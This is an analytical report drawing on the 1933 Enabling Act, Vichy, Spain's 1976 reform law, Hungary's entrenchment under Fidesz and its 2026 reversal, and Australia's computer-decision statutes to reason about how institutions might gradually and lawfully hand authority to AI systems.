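The French evidence on fear is mixed. Lacroix and colleagues find that Freemasons, whom Pétain's supporters were attacking, were 12 percentage points more likely to vote no than otherwise similar members. Jewish members, who also had good reason to fear the new regime, were no more likely to vote no. Fear evidently does not explain which members gave in, but it may still have been necessary to win the votes. In Germany, the Centre Party's deputies might well have voted no if they had not been intimidated.

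After the war, some deputies said they had been mistaken or deceived. Oskar Farny of the Centre wrote that nobody in 1933 knew which direction Hitler would take. But his party had warned of a Nazi dictatorship in its bulletin in February 1933, and in a confidential memo in early March it had recalled the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Kaas declared in a speech that month that his party would never let a single party monopolise Germany. Ermakoff therefore rejects miscalculation as the explanation and suggests that deputies made their choice first and then adopted beliefs that suited it.

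That seems too strong. Morsey finds from the Centre's internal discussions that Hitler's assurances impressed deputies, and Brüning recalled that resistance weakened after Hitler promised the letter. A deputy could know exactly what Hitler wanted and still hope that a signed promise would slow him down.

On the morning of the vote, the Centre's Brüning called the Enabling Act the most monstrous thing anyone had ever asked of a parliament. His colleague Friedrich Dessauer later wrote that the decision was among the hardest of his life. Their distress is hard to reconcile with some historians' alternative explanation, that the Centre's deputies agreed with Hitler more than they admitted, because they had never been firmly attached to democracy. At Vichy, too, some members who had voted yes left in tears.

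Political belief did matter in France, where left-wing members were 32 percentage points more likely to vote no than comparable right-wing members. But only 80 members in total voted no, although 535 belonged to parties that Lacroix and colleagues class as pro-democratic.

### Waiting for one another

Ermakoff's own explanation starts from the fact that most members were undecided. A few would have voted no regardless, a few were ready to change sides, and the rest watched their colleagues. At a meeting of the Centre's deputies on 23 March, Kaas said that nobody could take responsibility for an isolated vote and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized". Someone who votes with everyone else shares the blame and attracts no attention. So each member wants to vote as the others will, but nobody can tell how the others will vote while they are all waiting.

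Members of a parliament can arrive at a common position in two ways. In a cascade, some members commit themselves publicly, which persuades others to join them, and those persuade still more. In alignment by anticipation, members use private conversations or an event they all know about to work out what the group will probably do, and they do the same without anyone having to go first.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter formalised the cascade in 1978. In his model, each member has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that member will. Suppose ten members are deciding whether to declare support for a bill, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first member declares support unprompted, which is enough for the second. Those two are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have declared support.

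Now raise the second member's threshold from 1 to 2 and leave the others alone. The first member acts, but nobody else will move after only one person has, so the cascade stops there. The average threshold has gone from 4.5 to 4.6, and support has fallen from ten members to one. In general, if F(n) is the number of members with a threshold of n or less, a cascade that has reached n members grows to F(n), and it stops when

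F(n) = n.

This first happens at n = 10 in the original group and at n = 1 in the altered group. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the groups held very different opinions.

Even in the altered group, all ten members will support the bill if each expects the others to, because nine other supporters are enough to satisfy every threshold. But suppose the second member makes it known that he will never support the bill. The member with a threshold of 9 can now count on only eight others and drops out. That leaves too few for the member with a threshold of 8, and support keeps falling until only the first member is left. Real groups are rarely balanced so finely, but the example shows why a leader who wants unanimity might worry about a single open refusal.

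Brüning nearly broke with the Centre Party publicly. By his own account, he had drafted a statement resigning from the party and meant to walk out of the chamber if the letter did not come. Colleagues told him that a public break would confuse Catholic voters and destroy any hope of improvement, and he voted yes. Eugen Bolz, another Centre deputy, refused to consent in the party's trial vote and then, according to *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung*, went along with the majority.

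The Centre's decision also influenced its Bavarian ally. Hans Ritter von Lex, a Bavarian deputy, recalled in 1946 that news of the decision made a deep impression on his colleagues, who had been arguing over what to do. The next morning they heard that even Brüning had given in. Their party's chairman, Fritz Schäffer, said he had proposed that both parties resign their seats in protest. He said he dropped the idea after the Centre rejected it, because his own party was too small to act alone. This looks very much like a cascade, although all of these men had reasons after 1945 to attribute their votes to other people's decisions.

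A weakness of the threshold model is that nobody recorded the deputies' thresholds, and a historian who knows the result can always find a set that produces it. Critics writing in the journal *Social Science History* in 2010 also thought that Ermakoff had given too little weight to opportunism and, at Vichy, to the fear of retaliation. The title of one of these articles, *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality*, points to another difficulty. Members who wait for one another could just as easily all vote no, so alignment alone doesn't explain why they settled on yes.

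In Berlin, threats and promises seem to have given members something to coordinate on. At Vichy, Laval's manoeuvres probably did so, as Lacroix and colleagues suggest in a summary for VoxEU (2020). If so, fear and false assurances are part of the explanation, although Ermakoff rejects them. They made a yes vote the likely outcome, and many members whom they would not have moved on their own then aligned with their colleagues.

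### Who refused at Vichy

France published every member's vote, so researchers can study those who resisted their colleagues. Lacroix and colleagues combined the votes with an official biographical dictionary of members. They found 126 members from political dynasties, meaning a relative had held office before them. Of these, 66 belonged to dynasties that the researchers call pro-democratic, because the founder had opposed a monarchy or empire or supported one of the French republics.

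Of the 57 members of pro-democratic dynasties who took part, 12 voted no, or 21%. The figure was 11% for members without political relatives and 8% for members of other dynasties. The study then estimates a linear model,

probability of voting no = β₀ + β₁ × (pro-democratic dynasty) + β₂ × (other dynasty) + controls,

in which the two dynasty terms are 1 for members of such a dynasty and 0 for everyone else. The controls include age, occupation, education, war service, political orientation and home region. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more likely a member of a pro-democratic dynasty was to vote no than a member with no political relatives. It is 9.6 percentage points without controls and 15.1 with them.

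Two Corsican lawyers illustrate the difference. Paul Giacobbi, whose father had been a senator under the republic, voted no and later joined the resistance. François Piétri, whose family had included two senators under Napoleon III, voted yes and became Pétain's ambassador in Madrid.

The estimate depends on very few people. If four of the twelve had voted yes, the gap without controls would have been under three points. The team's earlier working paper, *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (2019), put the effect at 7.6 to 9.0 points. In the published study, the difference between pro-democratic and other dynasties is no longer clear after controlling for political orientation.

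The extra resistance of members from pro-democratic dynasties was weaker if they spoke often in parliament or had held a senior post there. It was stronger if they had served for a long time on a local council, or if the dynasty's founder had belonged to a local farming or labour association. The patterns for senior posts and council service are not statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. All four patterns fit the idea that members with strong ties outside parliament found it easier to defy their fellow members. In Ermakoff's terms, they may also have been conforming, but to a group outside parliament.

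### What carries over to AI

Both votes took place amid violence or military defeat, and both gave power to well-known men who wanted it. They show that a legislature can lawfully give up its powers, even when its members understand the consequences. They don't show that a legislature would hand its work to software in calm, ordinary times.

These cases weaken one reason for optimism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects leaders to coordinate once truthful advisers warn them that they are about to lose power. The Centre Party's deputies had plenty of warning, some of it from their own chairman, but they coordinated to vote yes. A warning helps only if members also expect that enough colleagues will act on it.

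Refusing should be much easier when the proposal is to automate a department, because a director who votes against it risks seeming old-fashioned, while the Social Democrats risked prison. *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010) describes Ermakoff's theory as being about groups that face possible persecution. A board deciding whether to buy an AI system doesn't face persecution, so the theory may not apply to it at all.

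However, the threshold model doesn't require persecution. An insurer that will let AI settle claims once three rivals do has a threshold of 3, and competition could start a cascade among insurers. If delegation spreads this way, surveys of managers' opinions about AI will poorly predict how much authority they hand over.

The closest German parallel to gradual delegation is probably the decrees and enabling acts of 1919 to 1923. Each dealt with a particular emergency, and together they made the 1933 request for an enabling act look familiar. But the 1933 vote still took place under threat. Spain is a better case for studying whether a ruling assembly would vote itself out of power in calmer conditions, since one did so there in 1976.

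## Spain 1976: a ruling assembly that approved its own replacement

General Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until his death on 20 November 1975. Political parties were illegal, and the 531 members of his parliament, the Cortes, represented town councils, the official trade union, families and other bodies the regime controlled. On 18 November 1976 the Cortes approved the Law for Political Reform, which replaced it with an elected parliament. The regime still commanded the army and police, so members had much less to fear than the deputies in Berlin or Vichy.

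### By Franco's own rules

Franco had chosen Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state, and his testament asked Spaniards to give the new king the loyalty they had given him. Juan Carlos kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who tried to loosen the regime through a series of separate bills. On 9 June 1976 the Cortes passed one that permitted political associations. Joining a party would remain a crime unless the criminal code was also changed, but the government expected to lose that vote and postponed it.

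The king asked Arias to resign on 1 July. Under Franco's rules, the king had to pick the next prime minister from three names proposed by the Council of the Realm. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, who presided over both the council and the Cortes, steered the council into including Adolfo Suárez, a second-rank figure from the regime's single party. Suárez came last of the three in the council's voting, but the king appointed him.

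Fernández-Miranda gave Suárez a draft of the reform law on 23 August. *Antecedentes de la Ley para la Reforma Política* (Gutiérrez Carreras, 2017) traces its essentials to earlier proposals and newspaper articles, although many accounts credit Fernández-Miranda alone. The law created a Congress of 350 deputies and a Senate, with all the deputies and most of the senators elected by universal suffrage. The official text, *Ley 1/1977, de 4 de enero, para la Reforma Política* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1977), bases democracy on the supremacy of the law, as the expression of the people's sovereign will.

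The law also made the next constitutional change easier. Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, explains that changing Franco's constitution required a two-thirds vote of the Cortes and a referendum. The old assembly had to reach two-thirds only once, to pass this law. After that, the new parliament would need an absolute majority in each chamber, or in a joint sitting if the Senate refused, and then a referendum.

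Hardliners said the procedure was a sham. Blas Piñar argued that Franco's statement of principles was permanent by its own terms, so no vote could repeal it. The bill's sponsors replied that the statement ranked no higher than the regime's other basic laws. Whichever side was right, this report treats the vote as a lawful step because the Cortes followed the procedure then in force.

Of the 497 members present, 425 voted yes, 59 voted no and 13 abstained. The bill would have failed if about 95 of its supporters had voted no. In a referendum on 15 December, 94% of voters approved it on a turnout of 77%, although the main opposition parties had called for abstention. Spain held its election on 15 June 1977, and the new parliament wrote a constitution that voters approved in December 1978.

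### What members hoped to keep

Members almost certainly understood the bill. The government had published it more than two months before the vote, and its opponents said loudly that it would dismantle the regime. Belén Landáburu, one of its sponsors, told the chamber that the new parliament would have the power to write a constitution.

But many members expected to stay in power. In October, Manuel Fraga and six other prominent Francoists founded Alianza Popular, a conservative alliance with about 180 sympathisers in the Cortes. Early polls were very promising for an alliance of the right. Its leaders wanted a majority voting system, which they thought would weaken the urban left, and threatened to abstain, which would have defeated the bill. The government kept proportional representation but agreed to make each province a constituency with a minimum number of seats, and to exclude very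 small parties. Dionisio Martín Sanz, a union representative, drew laughter and applause from the chamber when he joked that everyone debating electoral systems was really working out which one would bring them back to parliament.

Few members of the old Cortes won seats in the new parliament. In 1977, 85 of them stood for Alianza Popular or for Suárez's new party, the UCD. Twenty-seven of the UCD's 31 won seats, but only 10 of Alianza Popular's 54 did, for a total of 37 in a parliament of 557. Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, who had led the fight over the voting system, was not among them.

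Ambition cannot fully explain the vote, because 80% of the Cortes voted for the law and only 16% stood for either party. Some members may have wanted other kinds of influence. Ministers met members privately before the vote, and Suárez later recalled assuring them that they would have a place in the new system.

The king also influenced the vote. He had tied his own reputation to Suárez's reform by choosing such an unexpected prime minister, and assembly members who voted against it would be defying the man to whom Franco had asked them to be loyal. Suárez also explained his plan to the army's commanders on 8 September and won their consent, but he was deliberately vague about whether he would legalise the Communist Party. Federico Silva, a former minister who voted for the reform, wrote that this meeting had certified the regime's death.

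Pressure from strikes and demonstrations helps explain why the regime had to attempt some reform, but these had been more frequent in early 1976 than between June and November. The opposition's general strike on 12 November was the largest since Franco's death, yet it came nowhere near paralysing the country.

Fernández-Miranda also designed the proceedings to favour a yes. He ordered a roll call, so that anyone voting no had to do it publicly, and held a single vote on the whole bill instead of going article by article. He let the fiercest critics speak first, and their speeches had lost some force by the third day. He also hinted that the government could end the Cortes' extended term if members refused. Union representatives, a hostile group, held 27% of the seats but made up 56% of the 34 absentees. Their leader said that ten colleagues were on their way to a social security conference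 in Panama. Even if every absentee had come and voted no, the bill would have passed with 80%.

### Why the bolder reform did better

The same assembly had given Arias more trouble over much milder changes. When it finally voted on the criminal code bill in July, more than 230 members opposed it or abstained.

That is hard to explain if members simply voted for whatever they liked best. Place every possible regime on a scale from 0, Franco's system unchanged, to 10, a complete break with it. A member whose ideal is at x prefers a reform at r to no change if r is the closer of the two, which means that

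x > r/2.

If Arias's reforms stood at 3 and Suárez's at 8, a member's preferred position had to be above 1.5 to support Arias and above 4 to support Suárez. Anyone who voted for the bolder reform should therefore have accepted the milder ones. Yet Sánchez-Cuenca counts 190 members who backed Suárez's reform after opposing Arias's at least once, by voting against a bill, abstaining or signing a protest letter. He appears to count the 34 absentees as supporters of Suárez's reform, but at least 156 of the 190 must have voted yes, and it could not have passed without them.

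Colomer's *Transitions by Agreement* (1991) models the transition as a set of games between groups that rank continuity, reform and rupture differently. A pact is possible when acting separately would leave every group worse off than an agreement would. In Spain, the pact was within the ruling bloc. Sánchez-Cuenca reports that, in Colomer's fuller account, Suárez was talking to the opposition and could threaten to join it in a complete break if the hardliners blocked him. Arias could not make that threat because he had refused to meet the opposition's leaders.

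On the scale above, if the threat means that defeating the bill would lead to 10 instead of 0, every member with an ideal below 9 should prefer Suárez's reform at 8.

Sánchez-Cuenca finds no trace of this threat in the debate or the weeks before it. Suárez and the king insisted on never breaking the chain of legality, and the opposition, which Suárez was supposedly using to get the law passed, was striking against it. If he was only pretending to negotiate, well-informed hardliners would have seen through it.

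Sánchez-Cuenca calls the vote an "institutional suicide" and explains it as a result of coordination among members, drawing on Ermakoff's theory of abdication. Most members wanted above all to avoid ending up in a powerless minority. With Arias's separate bills, they had no clear idea what their colleagues would do, or what would happen if one bill passed and another failed. Suárez gave them one decision, and they could tell how the vote would probably go from the support of the king, the generals and the leaders of Alianza Popular.

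If the members who switched had changed only their expectations, they should resemble the members who had backed reform all along. Sánchez-Cuenca compares their ages, years of service and types of seat, and finds the two groups mostly similar. Those who refused were older, had served longer and were more often soldiers. He admits the statistics are not conclusive. They also can't rule out Colomer's explanation, because fear of a complete break could have led the same people to switch.

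Sánchez-Cuenca himself writes that many Francoists had begun to worry that a second failed reform would bring such a break closer. That worry could have had the same effect as the threat Colomer describes, even if Suárez never made it. The evidence favours Sánchez-Cuenca on what Suárez did, but Colomer is probably right that members were thinking about what would happen if the reform were defeated.

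The comparison with Arias also bears on the premise that institutions give away authority most easily in small steps, because in Spain the small steps met more resistance than the large one. But Arias had to win a public vote for each small step, and nobody has to hold a vote to change the default in an agency's software.

### How often rulers lose more than they meant to

The Cortes knew what the law would do but misjudged who would win afterwards. To find out how common such errors are, Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, used eight definitions of democratisation to collect 316 possible cases between 1800 and 2015. He dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform and wrote a history of each of the remaining 270, using more than 2,000 sources in total.

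Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than some other feasible choice, given the objective probabilities. A ruler who takes a sensible gamble and loses has not made a mistake, nor has one who gives up power to avoid bloodshed. He rated his confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale and counted a mistake if it "probably" or "very probably" contributed to the outcome.

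By this test, mistakes contributed to between 67% and 85% of democratisations, depending on the definition, with an average of 74%. Rulers deliberately chose democracy without a prior mistake in 23% of cases, and lost power despite making no clear error in the remaining 3%. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* gives the example of Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, the president of Ecuador, whom mass protests forced out during the Great Depression. The mistakes fall into ten kinds, and half of all cases involved at least two mistakes.

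| Mistake | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Repression that stirred up more opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as a lost war | 17% |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that would have divided opponents | 13% |
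| Failing to repress or watch opponents | 12% |
| Concessions that strengthened opponents | 10% |
| Choosing a leader who dismantled the regime or failed to defend it | 8% |

Most of these have little to do with legal reform. The closest match is the concession that strengthens opponents, as when Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reinvigorate the Soviet Communist Party and lost control of the results. Treisman puts Spain in the last row. He blames Franco, who chose Juan Carlos and let Suárez rise, rather than the Cortes.

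A reformer also cannot use the figures to estimate how risky a reform is, because they cover only cases that ended in democratisation and exclude rulers whose limited reforms stayed limited. Treisman acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim.

A more basic objection is that Treisman knew how each case ended. Someone looking back at a fallen ruler can nearly always find a move that would have improved the odds, and he counted only 3% of cases as unavoidable, which suggests that his test is easy to meet. He tried to guard against hindsight by rejecting about 7% of the supposed mistakes, because avoiding them would have required changing too much earlier history. A research assistant recoded 14 randomly chosen cases without seeing his results and found a mistake in 12, the same number as he had. But the assistant used the same sources and also knew the outcomes.

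Those sources include memoirs, which are poor evidence of what people intended. Miguel Primo de Rivera, a nephew of the founder of Spain's fascist party, signed the protest letter against the government in May 1976 and voted against the change to the criminal code in July. In November he opened the debate as a sponsor of Suárez's law. In his memoirs, he describes this as the consistent result of a course he began in 1964.

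Treisman expects such self-justification to hide mistakes and so make his count too low. It could also have the opposite effect if reformers who lost control later claimed to have wanted democracy all along and historians believed them. The 74% figure is best read as evidence that rulers often misjudge their position, with less weight on the exact number.

### Who was there to take over

The members who voted yes in 1976 could not reverse the law. Their assembly was due to expire in June 1977, and after that the only legal way to restore the old system was to win elections. This was fortunate for Spain, but lawful parliamentary votes had also given Hitler and Pétain full powers, and nothing in the Spanish procedure guaranteed a better result.

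Much of the difference came from people outside the regime. Socialists, Communists, Christian democrats and regional nationalists already had leaders and supporters, though most of their parties were illegal when the Cortes voted. They had almost no part in drafting the law, but they were ready to contest the election. Left and right then won similar shares of the vote, and Sánchez-Cuenca argues that this near-tie forced them to agree on a constitution.

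A legislature that handed its work to AI systems would need a similar group of people outside the arrangement who wanted the work back and could do it. The hypothetical benefits agency lost such a group when its caseworkers left.

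## Hungary since 2010: control entrenched through ordinary law

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026. In its first three years it rewrote the constitution, the electoral law and the rules for courts and media, and it gave its own nominees long terms in the bodies that might have restrained it. Parliament agreed to this without the pressure of an emergency, and no single vote decided the outcome. The government later ruled partly by decree, under emergencies it declared over the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but it had made most of these changes by 2013. In April 2026 the opposition won enough seats to start undoing them by lawful means, which neither the Reichstag nor the French parliament ever managed.

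### What two-thirds of the seats could do

In 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7% of the party-list vote and 263 of 386 seats (68%). BTI (2026), a country-by-country assessment of democracy, attributes the landslide to anger at the outgoing government and at how Hungarian democracy was working.

The constitution then in force let two-thirds of members of parliament amend it. One clause required four-fifths of them to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote could repeal that clause, and Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to do so in July 2010. The new majority amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year. In April 2011 it adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with only the governing parties' votes and no referendum.

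The Fundamental Law relies heavily on cardinal laws, which only a two-thirds vote can pass or change. Hungary had such laws before, but Fidesz greatly widened their scope. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts around 35 areas that cardinal laws govern, including family policy and taxation. A later government elected on a promise to change the tax system could not do so with only an ordinary majority.

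Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and let parliament choose its president. It also stopped the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws while public debt exceeded half of GDP, and debt has stayed above that level ever since. It cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. It reorganised the Supreme Court, cutting short the six-year term of its president, András Baka, at the end of 2011. Baka had criticised the reforms, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that his dismissal violated his rights. The first five members of a new Media Council were all Fidesz nominees with nine-year terms.

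The electoral law of 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats, 106 of them for single districts and 93 for national lists. Some mixed systems let votes for losing district candidates count again on the national list. Hungary's law lets the winner's surplus count again as well. If the winner gets W votes and the runner-up R, the winner's party adds

W − R − 1

votes to its list total. A party that wins a district by 30,000 to 20,000 therefore gets the seat and another 9,999 list votes. In 2014 Fidesz won 44.9% of the list vote and 133 seats, exactly the number it needed for two-thirds.

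Fidesz was still extending its appointees' time in office shortly before it lost power. Péter Polt's term as prosecutor general ran until 2028, but he resigned in May 2025 and soon became president of the Constitutional Court. According to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025), parliament elected Gábor Bálint Nagy to succeed him as prosecutor general for nine years, by 134 votes to 13. The change came ten months before an election and, whatever Polt's reasons for resigning, moved the next scheduled vacancy from 2028 to 2034.

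### Harmless parts

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American legal scholar who has studied Hungary for decades, calls this method "autocratic legalism". Leaders who have won a fair election use their mandate to change the law, following the required procedure, until nothing in it limits them. In a 2013 article she called the result a "Frankenstate". When critics object to any one rule, its government can name a respectable democracy that has the same one. The government may well be right, but no democracy has the whole combination.

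Hungary's budget rules made it possible for one government's appointees to force its successor into another election within a year, even if the successor had a majority. A three-member Budget Council could veto the budget if it would increase public debt while debt was above half of GDP, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. The president and the council's members had terms that did not end when a government lost an election. Fiscal councils, dissolution powers and long terms all exist elsewhere, although a fiscal council with a veto is unusual. No election was ever forced this way in Hungary, but a lawyer who checked the three rules separately could easily have missed the possibility.

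Checking combinations of laws is much more work than checking each one alone, because 35 laws make 595 pairs and 6,545 sets of three. Nobody is going to review them all, so it would be more practical to start with a bad outcome, such as a government that cannot pass a budget, and ask which rules together would allow it.

### Why outside review changed so little

In November 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges, treating it as age discrimination because that was the EU law it had broken. Hungary changed the rule, but other people had already taken many of the senior posts, and most of the judges who had held them did not get them back. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that in 2013 the government lifted the Constitutional Court's age limit, which kept in office five judges it preferred. Although a parliament can have good reasons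 to make judges retire earlier or later, it is harder to think of a good reason for doing both within two years. But a court hearing a complaint about one age limit has no occasion to consider the other.

In December 2012, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a package of "transitional provisions" that parliament had passed separately and declared to be part of the constitution. Parliament responded in 2013 with an amendment that wrote many of the struck-down provisions into the constitution itself. The same amendment allowed the court to review constitutional amendments only to check whether parliament had followed the right procedure, and the court accepted this limit.

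Other bodies assessed the reforms as a whole. In 2011 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, warned that settling so much policy by cardinal law put democracy at risk, since elections mean less when the winner cannot change policy. But the commission's advice is not binding. The European Parliament opened proceedings in 2018 that could have suspended Hungary's voting rights in the EU, but suspension would have required the agreement of every other member state, which never came.

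Financial pressure worked somewhat better. From 2022 the EU withheld billions of euros, and in 2023, to get some of it released, Hungary gave a council of judges more power. ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* describes 27 "super-milestones", including judicial independence and anti-corruption measures, that Hungary had to meet by August 2026.

### The case for the reforms

Orbán's first defence was his mandate. He called the 2010 result a "revolution at the voting booths" and said it entitled him to remake the state. His government also pointed out that the old constitution dated from 1949, when Hungary was under communist rule, although parliament had rewritten nearly all of it in 1989.

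Fidesz's sympathisers also defend the barriers it left behind. McCarthy's Heritage Foundation brief, *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (2026), argues that they helped protect Hungary's sovereignty against Brussels. The European Conservative's *'Restoring' the Rule of Law* says that a president's term is longer than a government's so that new governments have to cooperate with someone their predecessors chose.

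This last argument is good in general, and many democracies stagger terms for that reason. But staggered terms only divide power if different majorities make the appointments, and Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats four times in a row. It also did not respect Baka's fixed term when it came to power. In 2011, Orbán told an Austrian newspaper that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments on economic policy, which is hard to reconcile with wanting cooperation.

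### Undoing it

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party won the election on a record turnout of about 79%. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had broken with the Fidesz circle two years earlier. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives Tisza 53.18% of the list vote and 141 seats, against 38.61% and 52 seats for Fidesz. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that the result nearly mirrors 2022, when Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into 68% of the seats.

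Magyar asked eight senior office-holders, including the president and the prosecutor general, to resign by 31 May. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, reported that none had done so when the deadline passed. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. Gizińska and a summary by the law firm CMS, *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), describe the amendment's main changes.

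| Subject | Under Fidesz's rules | After the 17th amendment |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Constitutional Court | Parliament chooses | The judges choose |
| Constitutional judges | 12-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms, retirement at 70 |
| Review of tax and budget laws | Restricted while debt exceeds half of GDP | Unrestricted |
| Budget Council | Can veto the budget | No veto |
| Tax policy and basic pension rules | Two-thirds vote | Ordinary majority |

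The amendment also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen in 2024. He objected but signed it. According to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026), he said he had no choice. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka president with 140 votes. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) identifies him as the same Baka who lost his post as head of the Supreme Court in 2011.

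Nagy, the prosecutor general, resigned in July and left office in August, 14 months into his nine-year term. Polt and three other constitutional judges left on 1 September because of the new age limit. Parliament has elected six new constitutional judges since July.

Fidesz's side asked the Constitutional Court to stop the amendments. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) explains why the court refused in August, although Fidesz majorities had chosen its judges. Under a limit that Fidesz introduced in 2013, the court could check only the procedure, so several judges who disliked the amendments still voted to reject the challenges. Polt dissented. He wanted the court to consider first whether the new provisions were really constitutional rules, and he relied partly on the 2012 decision that Fidesz had overturned.

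### Why it was possible, and what it cost

Tisza won the legal power to change the system in a single election and used it within about three months. This was possible because votes still decided who won and because Fidesz's electoral law favors the party that comes first. If the three parties that entered parliament had shared all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a comfortable majority but 24 short of two-thirds. Magyar would then have needed votes from Fidesz to repeal its laws. People might have voted differently under another system, but the gap is large.

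So Hungary is weaker evidence for reversibility than it looks. ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* says that observers expected Orbán's appointees to obstruct a new government, especially after a narrow win, but that expectation was never tested. Poland gives some idea of what such obstruction might have looked like. The coalition that defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023 lacked the three-fifths of votes needed to override a presidential veto, and presidents allied with the old government blocked much of its court reform.

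Reversal also depended on the losing side's compliance. Sulyok could have refused to sign the amendment or sent it to the Constitutional Court. The government had threatened to remove him if he did, but the delay might have mattered.

Human Rights Watch and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which both opposed Orbán, support the aim of restoring the rule of law. But they object to a rushed amendment that removes particular people, because any future two-thirds majority could do the same. A new limit of 12 years in parliament will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. The amendment also gives a new asset-recovery office constitutional protection, so a future government will need a two-thirds majority to abolish it.

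Fidesz gave the Venice Commission a legal analysis of the amendment when a delegation visited Budapest in October. The commission's opinion is due at its session on 11–12 December, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026).

New laws can't repair everything. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) points to compromised institutions, abandoned democratic habits and an empty treasury. Tisza has most of the formal authority it wanted, but it will take years to tell how much effective authority came with it.

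### Permissions that add up

The permissions an agency gives to AI can accumulate in the same way. Suppose a benefits agency signs one contract for a system to choose which claims a person reviews, a second for the same supplier's system to sort appeals, and a third for it to compile the agency's error statistics. A procurement officer could approve each contract and point to another agency with a similar one. Together, the contracts would leave hardly anyone able to discover that the system was refusing valid claims. As in Hungary, a reviewer would have to start from that failure to see the problem.

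Of the methods used in Hungary, entrenchment rules carry over most directly to AI. A legislature could pass a law by ordinary majority that delegates decisions to an AI system and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal. A departing minister could also sign a twenty-year contract with a ruinous exit fee. Both arrangements would be just as hard to undo if the system worked badly, so a review of its performance would not detect the entrenchment.

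Fidesz, however, had a plan and gained from each step. Institutions that drift into delegating to AI have no planner, so their rules would probably be less coordinated and leave more ways to reverse course. Voters would also have no obvious person to blame. Magyar could campaign against a prime minister and name eight officials who should go, whereas a candidate who wanted to reform the benefits agency could point only to three routine contracts.

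Hungary's courts and universities had also gone on training lawyers who could replace the people Fidesz had put in the top posts. Baka had led the Supreme Court before, and ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) lists a law professor and experienced judges among the five constitutional judges elected in September.

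## Australia: statutes that let a computer decide

Two provisions that let a computer program make legally binding decisions, one for social security and one for visas, became law in Australia in June 2001. Parliament has since passed dozens more. These provisions are the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical benefits agency's statute, under which a system's output counts as the agency's decision.

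### One provision, read closely

The visa provision is section 495A of the Migration Act 1958. Parliament added it through the *Migration Legislation Amendment (Electronic Transactions and Methods of Notification) Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001). That Act is mostly about e-mail and the delivery of documents, and the five pages on computer decisions are in its second schedule.

Section 495A lets the immigration minister "arrange for the use, under the Minister's control, of computer programs" to make decisions, exercise powers, comply with obligations or do anything related to these. It applies to a list of provisions, mainly about applying for, processing and granting visas. Under the current text (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), the minister can add any other provision of the act by legislative instrument, a rule the minister makes without a new statute. The 2001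 version expressly let parliament disallow such additions.

An old authorisation can also cover a new system without anyone extending it. In 2012 a senator asked what law allowed a program to run SkillSelect, a new online system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The immigration department replied that the power to issue invitations came from a part of the act that section 495A already covered (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012).

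Under the act, the minister "is taken to have" made any decision the program makes, and no person has to decide the case. But an official to whom the minister delegates the power to grant visas must personally decide whether to grant each one, though others may do all the paperwork.

The next section, 495B, lets the minister replace a program's decision only if an officer has certified that the program was not functioning correctly. The new decision must be more favourable to the applicant and one that the same provision allowed. The minister has no duty even to consider a request. Many applicants can also appeal to a tribunal, and the minister can cancel some visas under other parts of the act.

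Legally, a program is "functioning correctly" only if its results comply with the act and would have been valid if the minister had reached them by other means. Software that runs exactly as its programmers intended is therefore malfunctioning if it misapplies the law. The test is sensible, but it depends on someone first noticing the wrong results and on an officer being willing to sign the certificate.

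The department does not use this power in full. It says it has used computers for more than 20 years to assess parts of visa applications, including in decisions to grant student visas, but that a human officer always makes any decision to refuse (The Koala News, *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). Section 495A covers refusals as well as grants, so this safeguard appears to rest on the department's own policy, which it could change without asking parliament.

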